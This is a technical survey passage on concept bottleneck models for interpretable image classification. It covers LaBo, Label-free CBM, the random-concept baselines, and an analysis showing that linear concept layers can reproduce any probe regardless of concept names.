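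Yang and colleagues then varied the selection method and the number of concepts:

| Concepts in the model | One image per class | All images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per class, chosen with F | 63.03 | 85.71 |
| 50 per class, chosen at random from the candidates | 59.24 | 85.06 |
| 50 per class, most similar to the class's images | 54.59 | 84.88 |
| 10 per class, chosen with F | 58.00 | 84.66 |
| 5 per class, chosen with F | 52.54 | 83.83 |
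| 1 per class, chosen with F | 41.89 | 78.95 |

The selection function adds almost four points of accuracy over random choice with one training image, but less than one point with all of them. With all the images, five concepts per class also do nearly as well as 50, and the source of the text hardly matters. On ImageNet, concepts from a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters gave the same 84.0% accuracy as concepts from the 175-billion-parameter model, and sentences from Wikipedia gave 84.1%. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of concept quality when there are enough training images. Yan (2023) found in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* that large sets of generated concepts did almost the same as random words.

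### What people saw in the pictures

Yang and colleagues also had people evaluate the concepts, which few earlier papers had done. For each dataset, they chose 20 classes and the five concepts with the largest weights for each class. Three Mechanical Turk workers per concept looked at ten photographs and marked those that the concept described. To measure factuality, they used photographs of the class. To measure groundability, they used the ten photographs that CLIP scored highest for the concept, which tests whether a high score means that the photograph shows what the concept describes.

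| | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| Random choice of concepts | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| Random starting weights | 14.1% | 20.2% |

Workers typically saw a concept in one or two of the ten photographs that CLIP scored highest for it. A high score for "white head with a black cap" in LaBo's output is therefore weak evidence that the photograph shows one. Yang and colleagues call the concepts "largely coherent, factual, and groundable by CLIP", which is hard to reconcile with these averages. They note that CIFAR's tiny pictures were difficult to judge, but groundability was also low on photographs of food (11.0%) and human actions (8.1%). About a tenth of the concepts contained words that most of their raters didn't know, which explains some of the low ratings. On ImageNet the results were better, and LaBo's concepts got higher ratings than those from WordNet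 or Wikipedia.

The selection function lowered average groundability from 22.5% to 14.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it favors specific, composite phrases that CLIP often fails to recognize. Another possible reason is that D(c), which is computed from CLIP's scores, is high for any phrase whose score differs between classes, whether or not the score reflects the phrase's meaning.

Some of the highest-weighted concepts can't be seen in a photograph. One for the tiger lily is "scientific name is lilium columbianum", and one for the arctic tern is about where it breeds. A concept for the Barberton daisy contains the dandelion's scientific name instead. CLIP may have learned some of these names from captions, in which case they work as class names that step 3 failed to remove. Because all classes share one list, a class can also pick up concepts that GPT-3 wrote for another. In CIFAR-10,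 "large bed in the back for carrying cargo" is among the top three concepts for "horse".

### Shorter and cleaner lists

Later researchers tried to shorten LaBo's lists. Shang and colleagues ran LaBo on CIFAR-100 with ten concepts per class and got 66.2% accuracy from 1,000 concepts averaging 27 letters each. Their own method, which assigns concept names to the residual, did slightly better with 387 concepts of about seven letters each.

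Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, kept the long list but used only a few concepts per image. Their model looks up one CLIP score at a time, always choosing the concept q that is most informative given the scores so far,

q_{k+1} = argmax_q I( q(X); Y | scores of q₁, …, q_k ),

and stops when it is confident of the label. On flowers, aircraft and human actions, it matched LaBo with 2 to 5% as many concepts. The price is a label predictor that is a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

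Chan and colleagues argue that their method needs no filter against class names, because "is it a blue jay?" is a poor question when there are many species. This is true only early in the sequence of questions. With 200 equally likely species, the answer gives about 0.05 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the species. Once earlier answers have narrowed the choice to a blue jay and one other bird, it gives a full bit, the most any question could give.

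Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a language model to revise the concept list based on how it performs. They note that LaBo used 10,000 concepts for the birds while Yan's method used 32. In each round, their system trains on a few images per class and deletes concepts that support no class or duplicate another concept's pattern of support. The language model then generates new concepts for the classes the system still can't identify. The system also uses the language model to flag concepts that are impossible for a class, and prevents them from counting toward that class.

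Jiang and colleagues report a 6% gain in accuracy. However, the text that CLIP scores in their system includes the class name next to the concept, as in Menon and Vondrick's method. That method lost a lot of accuracy without the class names, so some of the 6% gain may come from the names.

Simple filters remain common. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) starts from LaBo's published lists, deletes every concept that contains a class name, and then deletes any whose text vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of an earlier concept. Tapli and colleagues tried an entropy-based filter on a list that was three quarters real bird attributes and one quarter random words. Only 17.9% of the concepts it removed were random words, and the rest were real attributes.

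The lists also change from one run to the next. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), five runs of the same procedure for CIFAR-100 produced an average of 26 concepts per class, of which 17 remained after filtering. The five lists overlapped only moderately, so two people who follow the same procedure can get different explanations for the same photograph.

### One description per attribute

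Zhang and colleagues changed the structure of the list so that a horse can't use a truck's cargo bed. Each class gets one description for every attribute on a common list, such as the color of its beak or the shape of its tail. They built the lists with GPT-4o in three steps:

1. Describe: start with free descriptions of each class, for which they reused LaBo's concepts.
2. Summarize: go through the classes and name the attribute behind each description, reusing earlier names where possible. Then merge synonyms and drop attributes that are rare or not visual, such as smell.
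3. Supplement: write the descriptions that are still missing for each class.

This produced 37 attributes for the birds and 55 for ImageNet. The score of class i uses only that class's own descriptions and equals Σ_j w_ij s_ij, where s_ij is CLIP's score for the description of attribute j.

Restricting each class to its own concepts lowers accuracy. With 16 training images per class, models using Zhang and colleagues' concepts averaged 77.2% accuracy over eight datasets when all classes shared the concepts and 70.4% under the restriction. For LaBo's concepts, the figures were 71.7% and 69.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to misleading cues that a model can exploit when classes share a list. But a shared list also gives the model far more weights to fit, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of those cues alone.

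A shared list of attributes also makes it possible to add a class without training. The new class gets its own descriptions and takes its weights from classes with similar names. This worked well on ImageNet, where accuracy was 75.0% on the classes used in training and 73.9% on new ones, but on birds it fell from 91.9% to 27.8%.

The descriptions still need checking by hand. For the Boeing 727-200, the attribute with the largest weight is "model", and its description begins "a variant of the Boeing 727 series".

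## 2023: training any network's concept layer without labels

The CBMs of late 2022 used CLIP's image encoder as their backbone, so a hospital with its own classifier would have had to replace it. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP only during training. CLIP scores the training images on each concept, and a new layer on top of the hospital's network learns to produce a similar pattern of scores. Nobody has to label concepts, but the last layer still learns from ordinary class labels.

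The method has four steps:

1. Ask GPT-3 for concepts and filter its answers.
2. Run the training images through the backbone and through CLIP, and save the backbone's features and CLIP's concept scores.
3. Train a linear layer that turns features into concept scores.
4. Train a sparse linear layer that turns concept scores into classes.

The backbone stays frozen throughout. The whole procedure took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics processor, depending on the dataset. Step 2 took most of that time, and a user can reuse its results for later models.

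### Three prompts and five filters

GPT-3 receives three requests for every class. They ask for

- the features that matter most when someone tries to recognize it
- the things that usually appear near it
- its superclasses, the broader categories it belongs to

Each request includes two sample answers and is run twice. For a scuba diver, the request for features produced a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank. The request for surroundings adds concepts that aren't part of the object. The list for CIFAR-10 includes "a gas station" and "the sea", so a model may recognize a ship partly by the water around it. An ordinary classifier may do this too, but here a reader can see the weight given to the concept. For the bird dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the request for features.

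Five filters then shorten the list. The table follows a freshly generated CIFAR-10 list that started with 177 concepts.

| Filter | Deletes a concept if | Examples of deleted concepts | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | It has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Similarity to classes | Its similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | "a car", "a plane", "truck driver" | 164 |
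| Similarity to other concepts | Its similarity to a concept already on the list is above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Presence in the images | Its five highest CLIP scores average less than 0.25 | "passengers", "a mechanic", "long legs" | 147 |
| Accuracy of the layer, after step 3 | The trained score matches CLIP's with a similarity below 0.45 | "a bed", "a crew", "a wheel" | 142 |

Both text filters combine cosine similarities from CLIP's text encoder and a general sentence encoder. The presence threshold rises to 0.26 for the bird dataset and 0.28 for ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the thresholds mainly by trial and error.

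The presence filter is meant to remove concepts that the training images don't show, but it deleted "legs" and "long legs" for CIFAR-10, which has thousands of pictures of horses and deer. The filter measures how strongly CLIP responds, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP responds weakly to CIFAR's tiny pictures. The class-name filter also misses some near-synonyms. For example, the ImageNet list contains "a laundry basket", which means roughly the same as the class "hamper".

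The filters are meant to make the model readable, and they hardly affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.26% with all five filters and 86.56% with none. Without the filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car", while with them the largest weights belonged to four wheels and a steering wheel. On ImageNet, the filters cut the number of concepts from 9,087 to 4,380.

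### Matching CLIP's pattern of scores

CLIP's scores for the training images form a matrix P, with one row per image and one column per concept. The new concept layer is a matrix W_c that multiplies the backbone's features f(x):

f_c(x) = W_c f(x).

Let q_j be the list of scores that this layer gives concept j across all the training images. Training starts from a random W_c and adjusts it until q_j resembles CLIP's column P_:,j, by minimizing

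L(W_c) = − Σ_j ( q̄_j³ · P̄_:,j³ ) / ( ‖q̄_j³‖₂ ‖P̄_:,j³‖₂ ).

The bars indicate that each list is first rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to every entry separately. Each term of the sum is a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. Without the cubes, each term would be the ordinary correlation between the two lists.

Cubing the scores gives images with extreme scores more weight. Most photographs contain no steering wheel, and the small differences between their "steering wheel" scores mean little, but together these differences can outweigh the scores of the few photographs with one. If an image is 3 standard deviations above the mean in both lists, it contributes 3 × 3 = 9 to an ordinary correlation, as much as 36 images at 0.5, which contribute 0.25 each. With cubing, it contributes as much as 46,656 of those images. Cubing also keeps each score's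 sign, which squaring would lose.

Label-free CBM adapts *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a tool for naming the units of a trained network. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations over many images with CLIP's scores for thousands of words and picks the word that matches best. Label-free CBM instead fixes the word and trains the unit to match it. Oikarinen and Weng found that plain cosine similarity worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit.

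Oikarinen and colleagues tested the cubed cosine similarity on the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct name for each unit is its class. Using ImageNet's validation images, plain cosine similarity named 15.9% of the units correctly and the cubed version 87.4%. The best measure from *CLIP-Dissect* reached 95.0%, but it isn't differentiable, so gradient descent can't train a layer with it. The plain version, as *CLIP-Dissect* defines it, also omits the rescaling to mean 0, so cubing may not explain the whole improvement. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the cubed version as a loss.

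After training, the method drops any concept whose similarity to CLIP's scores is below 0.45 on validation images. Oikarinen and colleagues picked this cut-off by hand as a sign that a unit is interpretable. Because it measures agreement with CLIP, a layer that copied CLIP's mistakes would also pass. Later studies compared such scores with experts' labels.

### Reading and correcting a decision

The final layer uses an elastic net penalty and the solver that Wong and colleagues had developed for networks without named concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty's strength so that each class has 25 to 35 non-zero weights. On ImageNet, this leaves 34,550 of the 4.5 million weights non-zero.

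Before this step, they rescale each concept's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data. A concept's contribution to a class is its weight for that class times its rescaled score, and both numbers can be negative. If "a rosy breast" has a weight of −0.5 for some bird and a score of −1.2 (invented numbers), it adds 0.6 to that bird's total, and the explanation lists it as "NOT a rosy breast". In one such explanation, the main reason for "red-headed woodpecker" is "a red head", and the lack of a rosy breast is a further reason. LaBo's weights are all positive, so it has no explanations of this kind. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, object that Label-free CBM uses absent concepts too often, and that these are less informative than present ones.

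A user can still correct a single score. For one photograph of a strainer, the model gave "a hat" a score of 2.70 and predicted "poke bonnet", a type of hat. Setting that score to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer". Because of the rescaling, 0 is the average score across the training images. Few images show hats, so 0 is close to "absent" for that concept, but it would represent absence poorly for a concept that appears in half of the images.

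### The cost of names and the cost of sparsity

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.80 | 70.10 | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
| Standard, sparse final layer | 82.96 | 58.34 | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
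| Label-free CBM | 86.40 | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
| Label-free CBM, dense final layer | 87.50 | 67.93 | 74.25 | 48.25 | 74.09 |
| Number of concepts | 128 | 824 | 211 | 2,202 | 4,505 |

On ImageNet, the full model loses 4.2 points compared with the standard network. The dense version loses 2.0 points, so about half of the loss comes from the concept layer and the other half from sparsity. Sparsity accounts for nearly all of the loss on Places365 and none of it on the bird dataset.

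Oikarinen and colleagues compare their model with the sparse standard network and conclude that the concept layer does not reduce accuracy. This holds for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, where the concept model is 3 to 7 points better, but on the bird dataset and ImageNet it is about 2 points worse. The difference is probably due to the backbones. For the bird dataset and ImageNet, the backbone had been trained on the same classes, so a few of its features were enough to identify each class. For the other three datasets, the backbone had been trained on a different task, and the sparse layer could classify images better from named concepts than from the raw features.

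The lead over the post-hoc CBM is smaller than the reported accuracies make it look. On the bird dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.3% for their model and 59.6% for the post-hoc CBM, but their original network was 76.7% accurate, while the one Yuksekgonul and colleagues used was only 61.2% accurate. On CIFAR-100, they compare their 65.1% with the same early post-hoc result that Yang and colleagues cited, which is 4 points lower than the final post-hoc result.

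Thirty weights per class is still a long explanation. In Oikarinen and colleagues' examples, the five largest contributions often made up 60 to 70% of a decision in the sparse model, but only a few percent in the dense one. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49.2% of the model's predictions changed. A reader who sees only the top five concepts therefore often misses other concepts that decide the prediction. When they instead trained the final layer to use an average of five concepts per class, accuracy on ImageNet was 60.3%.

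*AnyBottle* (2026) argues that large, fixed vocabularies give models more concepts than any task or prediction needs. It instead builds up the list by adding whichever concept best explains the remaining errors.

### GPT-3 against ConceptNet

The post-hoc CBM took its concepts from ConceptNet. Oikarinen and colleagues ran their own method with both concept sources and the same filters, which makes the comparison fairer than one between two published models.

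| Source of concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 86.40 | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
| ConceptNet | 86.30 | 63.62 | 2.19 | 42.49 | 71.52 |

Outside the bird dataset, GPT-3's concepts give accuracy 0.1 to 1.5 points higher than ConceptNet's. ConceptNet works best for common single words, so Oikarinen and colleagues had to split longer names and look up each part. For the great white shark, they collected terms connected with "great", "white" and "shark". Surprisingly, a list built this way lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 points. Either the filters and the sparse layer discard the irrelevant terms, or accuracy depends very little on which terms the list contains.

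The birds are different because almost every class has a specialized name. ConceptNet has nothing useful on "groove-billed ani", and splitting the name doesn't help. The resulting accuracy of 2.19% is only slightly above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. GPT-3 can describe such a bird because the large body of ordinary text it learned from probably includes a description. Its main advantage over ConceptNet is therefore its coverage of rare classes. The accuracies give little evidence that it writes better concepts for common ones.

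### What crowd workers thought of the concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues later added a study on Mechanical Turk. For each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts, three workers saw the ten validation images with the highest scores and rated from 1 to 5 how well the concept's name described them. For comparison, workers also rated the names that CLIP-Dissect had given to the 2,048 units of the backbone's last hidden layer.

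The concepts averaged 3.91 and the backbone's units 3.65. Workers agreed or strongly agreed with the name in 76.4% of ratings for the concepts and 65.2% for the units. Four of the researchers rated a smaller sample without knowing which model each item came from. They were stricter, with averages of 3.66 and 3.30, but found a similar gap.

A gap of 0.26 is modest, given that nobody had trained the backbone's units to represent specific concepts. The test also covers only the ten highest-scoring images out of 50,000, so a concept could do well on it and still have unreliable scores on the ordinary images that users would mostly look at.

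In a second experiment, workers compared explanations of single predictions. Each explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most. Across 350 images, 64.2% of ratings favored Label-free CBM over the standard network, and 65.2% favored it over the standard network with a sparse final layer. Excluding workers who gave contradictory answers raised these shares to 74.4% and 78.8%.

Oikarinen and colleagues were surprised that workers had no clear preference between the sparse and dense versions of Label-free CBM. They suggest that the two versions often have similar top-five lists, and the workers couldn't see how much of the decision each list accounted for. The other comparisons have the same limitation. Workers judged whether a list sounded reasonable for the picture, and a list can do so while explaining only a few percent of the decision.

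### Five edits to an ImageNet model

Because the final layer is readable, a person can try to repair it. Oikarinen and colleagues sorted their ImageNet model's mistakes into four kinds: a wrong or ambiguous label in the dataset, a missing concept, a wrong concept score, and a wrong weight in the final layer. They edited the model only to correct mistakes of the last kind.

In one photograph, the model mistook a hamper for a shopping basket. Its highest-scoring concepts included "a basket", "a laundry basket" and "made of rope or string", all of which fit the picture. Hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets are, so the researchers chose "made of rope or string". They raised its weight for "hamper" by Δw and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount. If the wrong class leads by Δa, the concept's score is s, and the right class should end up ahead by a margin b,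 the change has to be

Δw = (Δa + b) / 2s.

The formula divides by 2 because the edit changes the weights of both classes. In an invented example, a lead of 1.5, a margin of 0.5 and a score of 2 give Δw = 0.5. A concept with a high score needs only a small change, which limits the damage to other predictions.

Five such edits changed ten weights. They corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy on the 50,000 validation images from 71.98% to 72.02%. The ten affected classes have 500 validation images in total, so the gain for those classes is 4.2 points. Oikarinen and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had edited a large, well-trained network by hand and improved its accuracy on the kind of data it was trained for.

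The gain would probably be smaller on new photographs, because the researchers kept edits that helped on the same validation images they used to measure the result. Editing is also a slow way to improve a model with 1,000 classes. It is more convincing as a way to fix a particular mistake that matters to someone, followed by a check on what else the fix changes.

### Specialist images

A hospital can now keep its own network, but the concept scores still come from CLIP, which learned mostly from everyday pictures and captions. Oikarinen and colleagues expect their method to do worse on medical images. They recommend the original CBM or the post-hoc CBM instead where concept labels exist.

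Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in *AdaCBM* for LaBo, which also gets its concept scores from CLIP. The table shows accuracies in percent for models that all use the same CLIP image encoder as their backbone.

| Model | Skin disease | Blood cells | Retinal disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no concepts | 80.9 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| LaBo, 50 concepts per class | 74.9 | 57.6 | 75.8 |
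| LaBo, trained much longer | 80.3 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| AdaCBM, 10 concepts per class | 82.8 | 74.1 | 78.3 |

On blood cells, LaBo is 17 points less accurate than a classifier that uses the same image features directly. Longer training reduces the gap to 5 points, so much of it came from too little training rather than from CLIP. AdaCBM closes the remaining gap by placing a small trainable module between CLIP's image encoder and the concept scores. The module is trained on the diagnoses, without concept labels, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the scores for "dome-shaped" or "light pink" have become more correct.

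Another option is to replace CLIP with a version trained on medical images. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to chest x-rays, using GPT-4o to write the concepts and CXR-CLIP to score them. But a medical model can also lower accuracy, which fell to between 68 and 72% when Chowdhury and colleagues tried BioMedCLIP on the skin images.

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object more generally that when CLIP supplies the scores, users see their own network interpreted through CLIP's measure of image similarity, and the concept layer may pick up CLIP's biases. Their method trains a small module that maps the network's features into the space of an ordinary text encoder. The module learns from class names alone, by reproducing the probabilities that the network already gives each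 class. Any word can then be scored by its similarity to the mapped features.

With the standard ResNet-50, this method reaches 73.9% on ImageNet, compared with 71.95% for Label-free CBM. But each of its classes depends on thousands of common English words, so the fairer comparison is with the dense version of Label-free CBM, which reached 74.09%. Because the method learns from class names, a high score for "claws" may mean only that the picture resembles a scorpion, whether or not the claws are visible.

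### Same accuracy, different explanations

Oikarinen and colleagues tested how much the randomness in GPT-3's answers matters by generating a second concept list for ImageNet and training a new model on it. The new model had 4,380 concepts and 71.89% accuracy, almost the same as before, but its explanations were often different. For one photograph, both models relied on "wipes" and "toiletries" but gave them different weights and combined them with different concepts.

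Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested smaller changes. They asked GPT-3 to replace 10% of the words in a concept list with synonyms and compared the concept values c₁ before the change with the values c₂ after it:

‖c₁ − c₂‖ / ‖c₁‖.

On four datasets, the values moved by 19 to 23%, while accuracy changed by at most about 0.3 points. Adding almost invisible noise to the images moved the values by 14 to 17%, so the wording may have caused only part of the first shift. Lai and colleagues reduced these changes by about 90% on average with extra training terms that keep the most important concepts in place when the input or the concept values change slightly. This makes explanations more repeatable but doesn't ensure that the concept scores are correct.

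## 2023 to 2026: why random words can score as well as real concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same accuracy on ImageNet with two different concept lists from GPT-3. In the same year, Yan's team found that even a list of nonsense phrases can do almost as well as GPT-3's concepts. They made each "concept" from one to five random English words. CLIP scored the photographs on these phrases, and a linear layer learned to predict the class from the scores. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the random phrases with that of the same number of GPT-3 attributes.

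| | 4 random phrases | 4 GPT-3 attributes | 512 random phrases | 512 GPT-3 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17 | 16.13 | 77.40 | 77.55 |
| Car models | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 |

With the long lists, random phrases came within one point of GPT-3's concepts on six of the eight datasets tested. The paper describes the two as performing equally well on birds, although the gap there is almost three points. Cutting the number of random phrases from 512 to 256 reduced accuracy on birds only slightly, but cutting it to 64 reduced accuracy sharply.

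They also tried phrases with similar meanings, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings". A long list of these did worse than random words, since wing color alone can't separate 200 species, but a short list did better. So what the concepts mean matters when there are few of them. With only eight attributes, asking GPT-3 for useful visual features gave 31.7% accuracy on the birds, compared with 19.6% for useless ones.

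### Choosing 32 attributes

Yan's team concluded that most of a long list is redundant and looked for a short one that works. Their method has four steps:

1. Train K vectors in CLIP's feature space, with no words attached, so that a linear classifier can predict the class from an image's similarity to each vector.
2. During this training, penalize vectors that stray from the region where the attributes' text vectors lie. The penalty on a vector E is its Mahalanobis distance, √((E − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (E − μ)), where μ and S are the mean and covariance of the text vectors.
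3. Replace each vector with the most similar GPT-3 attribute that no earlier vector has taken.
4. Train a new linear layer on CLIP's scores for the K chosen attributes.

With 32 attributes, this method reached 60.3% accuracy on the birds, about the same as LaBo with 200 attributes. Picking 32 attributes at random from the same pool gave 40.6%, and leaving out the penalty gave 55.9%.

A person can read 32 attributes, but some are odd choices. One is "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species", and because the final layer is dense, its score affects all 200 species. The choice of attribute pool also hardly mattered. Attributes that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's classes gave 60.4% accuracy on the birds. As in the method of Shang and colleagues, a useful direction can be given a poor name.

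### Random words next to a class name

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Waffling around for Performance* on Menon and Vondrick's method, which has no trained layer and keeps the class name in every text. They replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and random characters, such as "jmhj". Over eight datasets, class names alone gave 57.34% accuracy, GPT-3's descriptions 58.56% and the random texts 58.57%. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions beat the random texts by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

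Roth and colleagues favor averaging as the explanation. Each variant of the text shifts the vector for "waffle" a little, and the average over 30 variants represents the class more reliably than any one of them. If the descriptions themselves helped, using only the one that best fits the image should also work, but this lowered average accuracy to just below that of class names alone.

Consistently wrong descriptions still lower CLIP's accuracy, which fell to 55.03% when each class received another class's descriptions. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) reports that descriptions improve accuracy, even without the class names, if a method selects them using feedback from CLIP's feature space.

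The bird results from Yan's team follow from the algebra of two linear layers. Averaging can't explain them, because the team's random phrases contained no class names.

### How two linear layers can cancel the names

A linear concept layer with k concepts multiplies an image's d-dimensional feature vector z by a matrix W_c to produce the concept scores W_c z. A linear final layer W_F turns these into class scores W_F W_c z. The comparison model, a linear probe A, computes class scores A z directly from the features.

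Suppose W_c has rank d, which requires at least as many concepts as features. Different features then always give different concept scores, and the pseudoinverse

W_c⁺ = (W_cᵀ W_c)⁻¹ W_cᵀ

recovers the features from the scores, since W_c⁺ W_c is the identity matrix. Now choose the final layer W_F = A W_c⁺. For every image,

W_F W_c z = A W_c⁺ W_c z = A z.

The concept model makes exactly the same predictions as the probe, for any probe and any concept names. The argument still holds if constants are added to the layers or the concept scores are rescaled.

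In an invented example, a backbone has two features, z₁ and z₂. A probe scores the cardinal as 5z₁ + z₂ and the tanager as z₁ + 5z₂. The concept layer has three concepts with names from Roman law:

| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistrate | z₁ | 3 | −1 |
| Legal | z₂ | −1 | 3 |
| Emperors | z₁ + z₂ | 2 | 2 |

Here W_c has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and W_c⁺ has the rows (2, −1, 1)/3 and (−1, 2, 1)/3. By the formula, the cardinal's weights are five times the first row of W_c⁺ plus the second. A photograph with features (2, 1) has concept scores of 2, 1 and 3. The cardinal gets 3(2) − 1 + 2(3) = 11 and the tanager gets −2 + 3(1) + 2(3) = 7, the same totals as with the probe. The correct answer is the cardinal, and an explanation of it would attribute six points each to "magistrate" and "emperors".

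The weights aren't unique. The third score is the sum of the other two, so the cardinal's weights could also be 0, −4 and 5, which would give the same total for every photograph but remove "magistrate" from the explanation.

The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues computes 4,505 concepts from 2,048 features. If its concept layer has full rank, a dense final layer can reproduce any linear probe on those features. It can do so in many ways, because each class's weights can change along at least 2,457 independent directions without affecting any prediction. Such weights exist, but training may not find them. The dense version of this model stayed about two points below the standard network.

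### What breaks the equivalence

With fewer concepts than features, some information about the features has to go. Srivastava and colleagues worked out how much a random concept layer loses on average. Let the entries of W_c be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, let the probe for one class be f(z) = wᵀz + b, and let λ_max be the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. The expected squared error of the best linear layer on the k random scores then satisfies

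E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d.

Geometrically, the k rows of W_c span a random k-dimensional subspace of feature space, and the final layer can reproduce only the part of w that lies in it. Because the subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, that part contains on average a fraction k/d of w's squared length.

The CLIP model that Yan's team used has 512 features. By this formula, 256 random concepts miss half of w and 64 miss seven eighths, yet bird accuracy barely fell with 256. The bound is pessimistic because it treats the features as varying equally in all directions. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show that if the features lie in a subspace of only m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to rebuild them exactly. An easy task can need few random concepts, and *Concept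 Flow Models* reports 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 64.

The equivalence also fails when the weights are sparse. If a class can use only 35 of the 4,505 concepts, its weights can't match an arbitrary row of a probe on 2,048 features. Tapli and colleagues write that the concept layer of Label-free CBM is mathematically redundant because its two matrices multiply into one. This is right for the dense version but too strong for the sparse one, where the choice of concepts limits which products are possible.

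LaBo restricts its weights in another way, by requiring them to be positive and add up to 1 for each class. This rules out the −1s in the table above, but other weights can produce the same decisions. Adding 1 to both classes' weights for "magistrate" and "legal" changes both totals equally, and dividing all weights by 6 doesn't change which class ranks higher. The cardinal's weights are then 2/3, 0 and 1/3, and the tanager's are 0, 2/3 and 1/3. (LaBo's softmax can't produce an exact zero, but it can get as close as needed.) This may partly explain why random selection from GPT-3's candidates lowered LaBo's accuracy so little with full training data.

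A nonlinear function between the layers stops them from merging into one matrix, but it doesn't always make accuracy depend on the choice of concept names. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that if the function is invertible, as tanh is, a sufficiently flexible label predictor can undo it and rebuild the features.

### Counting the concepts behind each class

Srivastava and colleagues propose to compare models only when they use equally many concepts per class. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

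NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{ (W_F)ᵢⱼ ≠ 0 },

for C classes i and all concepts j. To set it to 5, they train a series of final layers with weaker and weaker sparsity penalties, take the one whose NEC is closest to 5, and delete its smallest weights until the number is exact.

Showing only the top five concepts of a denser model is no substitute for using a sparser one, and it is even more misleading for LaBo than for Label-free CBM. Deleting the weights of all other concepts changed 81.4% of the LaBo bird model's predictions.

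The table gives accuracy in percent at an NEC of 5, with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone. The last row is VLG-CBM, the paper's own model, which learns its concepts from an object detector's labels.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concept layer | 67.55 | 29.52 | 18.04 | 25.37 |
| Yan's method | 53.72 | 14.64 | 3.77 | 3.63 |
| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 24.27 | 41.97 |
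| Label-free CBM | 84.05 | 56.52 | 52.88 | 31.35 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 59.74 | 60.38 |

The random layer now scores well below most of the others, a gap that the usual accuracy figures didn't show. The method from Yan's team does worse than random, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Because its final layer is dense, an NEC of 5 limits it to five concepts in total, whereas the other models can use a different five for each class. The team's 32-attribute bird model has an NEC of 32, even though a reader has only 32 phrases to learn, far fewer than for a sparse model with hundreds of concepts.

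A low NEC doesn't always expose random concepts either, although Srivastava and colleagues present it as a way to control leakage. With a ResNet-18 already trained on the 200 bird species, a random layer reached 68.9% at an NEC of 5, about 15 points above Label-free CBM (53.5%) but below VLG-CBM (75.8%). The backbone's features are probably already so well separated by species that a few random directions are enough to tell them apart.

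The test gets weaker at a higher NEC. On ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, Label-free CBM leads the random layer by 19 points at an NEC of 5. The reported averages over six levels from 5 to 30 imply that its lead averages only about 3 points at the other five. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares earlier models at an NEC of 27 to 29. This makes the accuracy comparison fairer, but accuracy at those levels is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything.

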